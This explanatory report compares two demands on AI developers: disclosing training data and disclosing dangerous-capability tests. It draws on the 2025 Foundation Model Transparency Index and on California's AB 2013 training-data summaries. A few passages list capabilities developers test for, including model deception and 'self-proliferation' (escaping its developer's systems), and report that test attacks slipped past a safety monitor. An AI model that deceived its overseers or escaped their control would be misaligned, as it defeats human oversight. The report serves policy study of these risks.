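# Training-data disclosure and dangerous-capability disclosure: two competing demands on AI developers

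## What the two kinds of disclosure are and who asks for them

AI developers build a chatbot by training a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Outsiders can use the chatbot, but they usually cannot see the text it was trained on, and they have no easy way to find out how much it would help someone do serious harm. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have pressed developers to publish more about both.

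Training-data disclosure covers the data a developer used to build a model, including its sources, size, licensing and processing, and any personal data it contains. Capability disclosure covers what a model can do that could cause severe harm, and how the developer tested for it. Most calls for training-data disclosure come from harm-focused advocates, who prioritize present harms such as bias, privacy loss, unlicensed copying and poor labor conditions. Frontier-risk advocates, who prioritize catastrophic harm from the most capable models, ask mainly for capability disclosure. Some people belong to both groups.

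### One chatbot, two lists

A hypothetical company releases a chatbot to the public. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose AI model, the EU's legal term for a model that can do many different tasks (the usual US term is "foundation model"). To build the model, the company crawled the web, bought a news archive, downloaded a large collection of books from a site of doubtful legality, and paid contractors abroad to rate draft answers. The company is also a frontier developer, meaning it trains models above a size set by law, usually measured in computing operations.

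A harm-focused advocate would want the company to publish:

- the sources of the data, roughly how much came from each, and what the company filtered out;
- the provenance of each part, meaning where it came from, who made it and on what terms the company obtained it, licences included;
- whether the data contains personal information, and whether the people concerned agreed to its use;
- how often the chatbot goes wrong for different groups, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects;
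- who labelled and rated the data, and what they earned.

(Error rates are, strictly speaking, a fact about the model and not about its data. They belong here because the same people ask for them.)

A frontier-risk advocate would want:

- the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could act outside its developer's control;
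- the thresholds at which a result would make the company add safeguards or hold the model back;
- the safeguards themselves, and how well they stood up to attack;
- the security of the model's weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards;
- who ran the tests, and with what time and resources, an item that *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) spells out down to the number of weeks or months the testers get.

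Developers usually publish their thresholds and promised responses in a safety framework, a plan that lists which risks they test for, what results trigger action, and what action follows. They usually publish test results in a system card (also called a model card), a report released with the model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards.

Each kind of disclosure can vary widely in how much it reveals. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank levels of training-data disclosure from written descriptions, through "membership access" (anyone can ask whether a given document is in the data) and access to a sample, to access to everything. A shopper who wants to avoid products built on personal data may need only a written description. A novelist who wants to know whether a chatbot's maker copied a particular book needs membership access. An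 auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the public needs a large random sample or the whole set.

Outsiders cannot check most of the written descriptions against the chatbot itself. Shen and colleagues note that querying it will not reveal whether people consented or whether the contractors earned the stated wage. A claim about hacking skill is easier to check because an outside tester with good enough access can rerun the test.

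### Where the demands came from

The request for data documentation is the older one. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics and test results. The paper proposes a list of questions for dataset creators: who funded the dataset, what it contains, whether the people in it consented and can revoke consent, what licences apply to outside material, and how much crowdworkers were paid. Bias was the main worry. The paper cites tests of three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for dataset creators and the engineers who reuse datasets, but also for policymakers and the people in the data. They did not intend a datasheet to prove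 what a dataset contains.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that a model be accompanied by a one- to two-page document giving its results for each demographic group and for combinations such as age and race together. They warned that the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and in that case asked only for minimal information, such as how the data divides among groups. A developer could therefore publish an acceptable model card that disclosed almost nothing about where its data came from.

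Later researchers audited the licences of datasets in circulation. Shen and colleagues credit that work, along with the documentation proposals, with motivating legal requirements such as California's training-data law, AB 2013. Datasheets are an established idea, but their adoption is incomplete. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter an organization's registry without one. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined public datasets and found that documentation was most complete on uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing, the sections that rights holders and privacy advocates need. These gaps appeared even though the creators had chosen to publish their datasets.

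Capability disclosure took shape in 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, noted that developers already tested models for gender and racial bias, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text. They wanted to extend the tests to risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. Their table lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its developer's systems and keep itself running elsewhere. They also wanted tests of whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully.

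Two months later seven companies made voluntary promises to the US government, and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model) on biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish a report on each significant new model. Those reports had to cover safety tests, fairness and bias, but included dangerous-capability results only as far as it was "responsible to publicly disclose" them. None of the commitments requires companies to publish where their training data came from. The word "provenance" in the text refers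 to marking images and audio as AI-generated.

Companies also wrote their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and those without a framework promised to publish one, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each framework had to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They also promised to be publicly transparent about these measures, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial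 information to a disproportionate degree.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. The voluntary period left few people satisfied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that companies should disclose how they keep such promises, in a form that outsiders can verify. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a harm-focused group, complained of "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that Fergusson and Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies' safety practices, agreed that the commitments were weak.

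### What each disclosure is for

Training-data disclosure is supposed to help people enforce rights they already have and choose between products. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) describes the intended readers as copyright holders, privacy advocates, critical researchers and customers. The first three could check whether a company respected their interests, and customers could pick a system that suits them. With the imagined chatbot, the novelist could sue and a hospital could buy from someone else. The argument about choice is weaker than the one about rights because, if every good model learned from roughly the same scrape of the internet, as Shen and colleagues point out, a customer who dislikes the practice has no alternative.

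Capability disclosure is supposed to give warning of severe risks and let others check a developer's judgment about them. Shevlane and colleagues say it could take the form of reports of alarming results to other developers or regulators, risk assessments that outsiders can criticize before release, scientific publication, and demonstrations for policymakers and the public. It is mostly useful to officials, scientists and rival developers, because people cannot sue over a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

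This affects who has to see the information. Regulator-only disclosure, which goes in confidence to a government body, can achieve much of the purpose of disclosing a biological-weapons test. It helps the novelist much less, because the novelist never learns that there is a claim to bring. Public disclosure therefore matters more to harm-focused advocates on average, though they don't all insist on it.

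### Who asks

Timnit Gebru, the first author of *Datasheets for Datasets*, still began her answer with that paper when Julia Angwin of The Markup asked what oversight of language models should look like. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published a 2023 statement in which she and her listed co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models, answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* endorsed their account of the harms and called for rules grounded in people's rights. EPIC directly demanded disclosure of training data in a complaint against OpenAI. MLex reported that, according to EPIC, the company "has ceased publication of any details" about the data behind its newer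 models.

The frontier-risk side includes Shevlane and colleagues and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified the security of model weights and public reporting on capabilities as themes of the White House commitments. The two sides have argued publicly about priorities. An essay in Scientific American contrasted wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft with the "end-of-days hype" around AI firms, citing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk as an example of that hype.

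The dispute over which AI risks to prioritise does not divide people neatly on disclosure. On September 17, 2024, one witness from each side testified at the same US Senate hearing. In *Written testimony*, Helen Toner (2024) drew on her years in AI policy and on OpenAI's board to warn about smarter-than-human systems, then asked Congress to require transparency on training data, capability testing, safety testing, risk management and real-world incidents. In *Written Testimony*, Margaret Mitchell (2024), first author on the model cards paper, asked for documentation of consent, licences and performance across groups. She said of present harms and existential risk that "the solutions are largely the same."

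Mitchell reasons that models tend to produce things resembling their training data, so someone who knows the data can predict bomb-making instructions as well as discriminatory text, and that controlled experiments on models of increasing size would make those predictions more precise. Shevlane and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise, that large models acquire abilities their developers neither sought nor foresaw, so somebody has to test the model itself. Mitchell acknowledges that such "emergent" abilities are disputed. If they are common, even a perfect account of the data would leave most of the risks on the frontier-risk list unaddressed, and "largely the same" is too strong. It seems safe to say either way that knowing the data helps a developer respond to a bad test result, since Shevlane and colleagues suggest changing the data as one response.

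Others have asked for both kinds of disclosure without basing their argument on a shared solution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing and downstream impacts as areas where the public knows too little. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

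### Three ways the demands can compete

A bill can include only so many duties, because its sponsors have to negotiate each one and each gives opponents something to attack. A drafter may therefore keep the weapons tests and drop the disclosure of data sources, or the reverse. The White House commitments look like an example, since they list weapons and cyber risks in detail but don't mention data sources. They are weak evidence, though, because the text does not show that anyone proposed a data item and gave it up for a capability item. Establishing that would require a drafting history.

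The two demands can also compete inside a company, if the developer will disclose only so much and can choose what to disclose. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 fits this description. OpenAI reported tests of the model's skill at cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals, but its technical report gave no details of how the company built the dataset, an omission that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) singled out. But a company also has reasons to hide its data that are unrelated to capability tests, such as copyright litigation, which Orr says gives developers a reason to say little. OpenAI might well have withheld details of the dataset even if nobody had asked it to disclose dangerous capabilities.

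Finally, publishing what one group wants can create a risk that the other group cares about. Shevlane and colleagues warn that published capability results could encourage new weapons programs, and that test questions and techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities are useful to attackers. These risks come from disclosures that frontier-risk advocates themselves request. Training-data disclosure conflicts with the policy Shevlane and colleagues sketch for sharing problems between developers, which by default limits the description of a model's training to a high-level overview. Publishing a full dataset could also reveal any hacking or bomb-making instructions it contains, along with people's private information. Mitchell proposes showing such material to vetted parties under a confidentiality agreement. The conflict is probably confined to full datasets and detailed training recipes,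 since a list of licences or of contractors' earnings would not help anyone make a weapon.

### Questions to ask of each case

A statute, a lawsuit and a scorecard are hard to compare unless the same questions go to each of them.

- Which items must the developer disclose, and in how much detail? "The data includes copyrighted books" and a searchable index of titles would both count as disclosure of sources.
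- To whom? The choice runs from the public, through vetted researchers and auditors, to a regulator alone.
- What may the developer redact, that is, remove from a required disclosure? The usual grounds are security and trade secrets, meaning business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret.
- What penalty follows if the developer publishes nothing, or something false? Shen and colleagues give a discouraging precedent from food labels. In random samples in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.
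- Who asked for the disclosure? Support from both groups for a single text is evidence against rivalry, at least in that case.
- Who resisted, and on what grounds? A company that fears copyright suits will fight over data sources whatever it thinks of weapons tests, and dropping the weapons tests from a bill would not win it over.

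## What companies disclose by choice: the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions since 2023. Companies take part voluntarily, and the only penalty for disclosing nothing is a low score, so the index is a fair record of what developers publish when the choice is largely theirs.

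*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the flagship model each had in May 2025. It appears to be the latest edition, since the index's website listed nothing newer in July 2026. Newer models have since replaced some of the scored models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The scores therefore describe the companies' practices in mid-2025, which may have changed.

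### How a company earns a point

The index asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure, and its score is the total. The indicators fall into three domains:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model. Twenty of these concern data, and the others cover matters such as computing power, energy use and cost.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself and its release. Four concern capabilities, five concern risks, and five concern mitigations, meaning the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks.
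- Downstream (36 indicators) covers what happens after release, such as usage policies, numbers of users and the reporting of security incidents.

Each indicator has a fairly exact standard. To get the point for data size, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, broken down into text, images and so on. For public datasets, it has to name only the five largest sources, so "the Pile and Common Crawl" (two well-known public collections) would be enough. Some standards are stricter than in earlier editions, when a company could earn a capabilities point for saying its model could do "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it deliberately worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior.

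Of the 23 companies the index team contacted, seven (30%) agreed to write reports answering all 100 questions, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company, which Wan and colleagues do not name, said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to enterprises. The team then compiled reports from public documents for six important companies that had not written their own, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using an AI agent to help with the search.

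Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them or publish more information. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

### The overall scores and the drop since 2024

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came next. Both are smaller companies that, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14.

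Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models, and all five scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which is why Stanford HAI titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Much of that drop reflects changes in the index, though. Four companies were new to it, and they averaged under 22. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points. Even their scores are not directly comparable across the two years, because 55 of the indicators are new, 36 were altered and only nine are unchanged.

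Better evidence of declining transparency comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4. Some prominent developers became more secretive, but IBM and Writer became much more open over the same period.

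### Training data against risk tests

The table gives each company's total score and the share of points it earned on five topics. Data acquisition covers where the data came from and on what terms. Data properties covers the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether any outsider can inspect it.

| Company | Total | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
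|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
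| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% | 40% | 32% | 37% |

(The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The averages in the index only weakly support the common assumption that companies disclose their tests more readily than their training data. Data properties is the lowest-scoring topic, but the average score for risks is 32%, compared with 31% for data acquisition.

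The gap is larger without the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other ten companies average 15% on data acquisition and 6% on data properties, against 22% on risks, 30% on mitigations and nearly a third on capabilities. The gap is widest at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta don't fit the pattern so well, since each scored higher on data acquisition than on risks, and Alibaba earned a few points for data and none for risks or mitigations. So the assumption holds for some of the best-known frontier developers but not across the industry.

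Twelve of the 13 companies, all but Midjourney, published capability results, but most of those results concern ordinary skills such as coding, where a good score also serves as advertising. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues think fear of liability is one reason, because a published risk could help somebody sue. Five companies disclosed the size of their training data, so publishing risk-test results was, if anything, slightly less common.

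The index's "risks" are also much broader than the dangerous capabilities that worry frontier-risk advocates. They include bias, harassment and leaks of personal information as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and one indicator covers the test results for all of them. IBM has a perfect risk score, but the results Wan and colleagues quote from its report are for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaked personal data. None comes from a dedicated test for biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 60% but published test results for both, so a frontier-risk advocate would learn more from either of them than from IBM.

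### Where the test disclosures fall short

Outsiders can rarely rerun the companies' tests. AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability results. Only IBM did so for its risk evaluations, and no company did for its mitigation evaluations. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much a high score reflects memorized answers.

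Some of this secrecy is defensible. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the center that hosts the index, Anthropic says it keeps some tests private because they contain dangerous information and because published questions could end up in training data and spoil the test. Shevlane and colleagues also raised the first concern. The indicator requires code and prompts for every risk test, so a company with serious biological-weapons tests probably shouldn't try to earn the point. IBM's tests were presumably less risky to publish.

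Withholding information about outside testers is harder to defend. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed whom they contract to assess risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. A separate indicator covers who tested the model before release and on what terms, including who controls publication of the findings and whether any payment was made. Anthropic named several outside testers, among them Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the US and British government institutes for AI testing, but did not earn the point because it left out the terms. Publishing those terms would not help a terrorist, and readers need them to judge how independent the testers were.

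Companies were also more likely to describe their safeguards than to show that they work. Eight listed the mitigations they apply in post-training, five matched them to particular risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published measurements of the mitigations' effect. Frontier-risk advocates care a good deal about thresholds, and seven of the 13 companies disclosed what level of risk would make them delay a release or add protections.

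In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights, partly because the index prompted new disclosures. This is better than one might expect, since Wang, Huang and colleagues, in their study of the White House commitments, found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other facts, both earned this point.

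### OpenAI's o3, item by item

OpenAI wrote its own report, so its low score on data can't be blamed on the index team missing a document. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company earned one of the 20 data points. It named its web crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it. Its answers to the other 19 questions were as follows:

- On its methods of acquiring data, OpenAI repeated a sentence from its system card about public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. The scorers found this too unclear.
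- On its methods of processing data (three questions), it mentioned "rigorous filtering" and the removal of personal information and harmful content, without enough detail for a point.
- On the remaining 15, it answered "Not disclosed". These cover the public datasets it used, its use of customers' data and how it notifies them, its licensed sources and what it paid for them, its human-made and synthetic data, and the size, languages, subject matter and accessibility of the whole collection.

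For risks and mitigations OpenAI earned seven points out of ten. It disclosed:

- the risks it considered, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement;
- the results of its risk tests;
- the parties it contracted to assess risks;
- its mitigations, which risk each one addresses, and how much they helped;
- its protections against theft of the weights.

It did not earn the two points for letting outsiders reproduce its tests or the one point for outside testing before release. On the four capability indicators, it earned one point, for publishing results.

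The novelist trying to find out whether a book was copied could use this only to block GPTBot from a personal website in future. A biosecurity specialist would learn more. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitor for dangerous biology requests caught 98.7% of a set of test attacks and missed four. The specialist couldn't rerun the test, but could at least ask whether four misses are too many.

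Anthropic's results look very similar to OpenAI's. It earned the same seven risk and mitigation points, and three of the 20 points for data. One of those three was for a list of acquisition methods that a lay reader might struggle to tell apart from OpenAI's: web crawling, third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data generated in-house. A yes-or-no score turns a small difference in wording into a full point, so gaps of a few points between companies don't mean much.

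### What a point is worth

The scorers check that a company has answered the question, but nobody audits whether the answer is true. A company can also earn some points by explaining what information it lacks and who holds it. The company Writer received full marks for usage data this way, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its model. The same rule applies to the question about the pay and location of data workers. The rule is reasonable because such admissions are useful, but a company with a full score may not have disclosed all the information requested.

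All indicators also count equally, so disclosing the name of a web crawler earns as much credit as disclosing the results of every risk test a company ran. Data has 20 indicators, while risks and mitigations together have 10, so a company that is open about its data but says nothing about risks can outscore one that does the opposite. The topic scores are therefore more useful here than the totals.

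Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the index team compiled. Part of this gap reflects real openness, and part arises because companies can report unpublished facts that no outside team could have found. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total scores.

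Whether a company wrote its own report affects the comparison between data and risk disclosure. Only companies that wrote their own reports scored on 59% of the upstream indicators, compared with 17% of the model indicators. A team searching public documents can find risk tests in a system card, but usually finds little about data there. Some of the apparent reluctance to disclose data may therefore be a refusal to fill in a long form, although OpenAI filled it in and still disclosed almost nothing about its data.

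IBM and Google have partnerships with the Stanford institutes that host the index. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. Google scored 41, so a partnership at least doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Why companies withhold data, and whether risk reports crowd it out

Anthropic said of 27 indicators that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantages. On licensed data, it added that naming sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Harm-focused advocates would dispute that, since getting permission and paying for it is a large part of what they mean by responsible development. Google was more specific, arguing that details of its training data would help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material where Google is likely to collect it.

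Wan and colleagues put more weight on copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. They also point to business customers, who take on some of a model's legal and practical risks when they build products on it and so have reason to ask about the data. Most people chatting with a consumer product never ask. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with ones "trained on pirated data". The customer explanation fits the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, although Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

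None of these explanations involves a company giving up data disclosure because it had already reported on risks. The scores don't show signs of such a trade-off either. Across the 13 companies, those that disclosed more about data acquisition also tended to disclose more about risks (the correlation is about 0.7, or about 0.6 without IBM). This is weak evidence, because a company that takes the index seriously will score better on both, which could mask a trade-off within a particular company. A trade-off is most likely at OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored well on risks and poorly on data, though copyright suits could also explain why they disclose little about data.

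## California's training-data law and the summaries companies posted

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to publish a summary of their training data. Its author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the summaries to compare products and decide which to trust. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each posted one, but the novelist from the opening example could not learn from them whether any of the companies had used the book.

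### What the law requires

The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not people pay for them. It has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups as well as to OpenAI. It probably also applies to firms that take another company's model and train it further for their own purposes (fine-tuning). *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) and a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), both read it that way. Shen and colleagues, however, describe a late amendment as limiting the duty to a system's original developer.

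Before each release or substantial modification, the developer must post "a high-level summary of the datasets" on its website. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve categories that the summary has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range;
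4. the types of data points;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers with individual identities removed;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
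10. the period in which the developer collected the data;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is generated artificially.

Half of the items on the law's list are "whether" questions, most of which a company could answer in one word. The list leaves out error rates for different groups and data workers' pay, and a company doesn't have to state whether people consented to the use of their data.

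The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity (roughly, protecting networks and people from attacks and fraud), systems used only to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security or defense and available only to federal bodies. The law firm Pillsbury points out that AB 2013 neither expressly lets developers leave out trade secrets nor overrides California's general protection of them. Whether developers can leave them out is part of xAI's lawsuit challenging the law.

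The statute names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. That sum would be negligible for OpenAI unless a court counted a great many violations. Private parties can also sue, but they have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they can win only restitution or a court order.

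### How the bill changed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), as Irwin introduced it that January, covered every kind of AI and required "a description of each dataset", but its list of required items was short. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that added items on copyright, personal information and the number of data points. Legislators had started to soften the bill by the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote its own analysis, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), for a June hearing.

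| | January 2024 | April 2024 | June 2024 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | All AI | All AI | Generative AI |
| Form of disclosure | Description of each dataset | Description of each dataset | High-level summary | High-level summary |
| Number of data points | Not required | A number, or an estimate for changing datasets | A general range will do | A general range will do |
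| Sample values from the data | Not required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Personal information | Not required | Whether included | Whether included | Whether included |
| Cleaning and processing | Not required | A description | A description | Whether any took place, and why |

Shen and colleagues trace most of the softening to industry. Opponents said the bill was technically hard to comply with, defined terms vaguely and did too little to protect trade secrets. Committee amendments then replaced the description with a high-level summary. Lobbyists also argued that revealing training data would hurt competition, and the Senate version allowed ranges and added exemptions. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the phrase "but not limited to", but it is still in the law.

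A coalition that included TechNet, another industry group, wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI. The Senate later narrowed it to generative AI instead. This probably pleased the banking and insurance associations that opposed the bill, since much of their members' AI makes predictions rather than generating content. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers use AI to decide whom to hire and how to rate their staff. The change was a loss for the federation because the enacted law doesn't cover a system that only scores job applicants.

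The other supporters in June 2024 included Concept Art Association, the privacy and civil-liberties groups Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, several Democratic Party organizations, and the Transparency Coalition, whose founders testified for the bill and suggested changes to its text. None of the nine supporters works mainly on catastrophic risk. The final votes were 75–0 in the Assembly and 38–0 in the Senate, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*.

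This drafting history shows no sign of a trade between the two kinds of disclosure. None of the four versions required a dangerous-capability test, so nobody gave up a data item to keep one. Another bill, SB 1047, covered the safety of the largest models and reached the governor's desk in the same session. The training-data bill lost detail because businesses objected to its cost and breadth and wanted to protect their secrets.

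The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an article reporting that OpenAI had cited both competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models" when it declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset. The same article cited a newspaper column accusing companies of using "speculative fears" to deflect awkward questions. A general appeal to safety is a weak reason to oppose AB 2013, because it is hard to see how a one-page summary could help anyone build a weapon.

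### Three companies' answers

The summaries are easiest to compare on copyright, personal information and aggregate consumer information. OpenAI's answers come from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Shen and colleagues quote Google's, and Goodwin describes Anthropic's, as does the writer Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

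| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Uses data that "may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain | Datasets "may include or reference" protected material, used under licenses or "pursuant to law" | Data "may include" material under others' intellectual property rights, and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it; OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount | Some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information" | "Incidentally" present in data from the internet |
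| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it | Covered by the same sentence | May be included "to the extent" it is present in web content or acquired datasets |

The statute requires a company to state whether its datasets include these things, and saying that they "may" does not answer the question. Google comes closest to saying yes on the last two, but its "and/or" leaves unclear whether it means both or only one. Johnston calls Anthropic's statement on aggregate consumer information trivially true, since any company could say that its data includes such information if it is there.

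Goodwin attributes the vagueness on copyright partly to the difficulty of checking the status of material from the web. That difficulty excuses vagueness about a single page or photograph, but not about a whole dataset. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so a large web crawl is certain to contain some copyrighted material, and both companies could have written "yes" without checking anything.

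Anthropic's summary is the longest, and Johnston thinks it may be the best of a poor group. It mentions the company's web crawler and its tools for obscuring sensitive data. But Johnston doubts that it meets even the letter of the law. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", while OpenAI says "trillions" and Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Johnston estimates that Anthropic understates the size by four to six orders of magnitude. That may be too harsh, but even if "billions" means anything up to a trillion, Anthropic's figure would be at least 15 times too low for a dataset the size of Llama 3's. For collection dates, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest public model at the time.

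Johnston found that the summary also omits two sources revealed in litigation. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, and in 2024 it started buying printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. A separate notice on Anthropic's website does list "physical texts" among its sources. The law covers only datasets used in development, and the court record shows that Anthropic kept some of the books without training on them, but the omission is still hard to reconcile with a duty to list sources.

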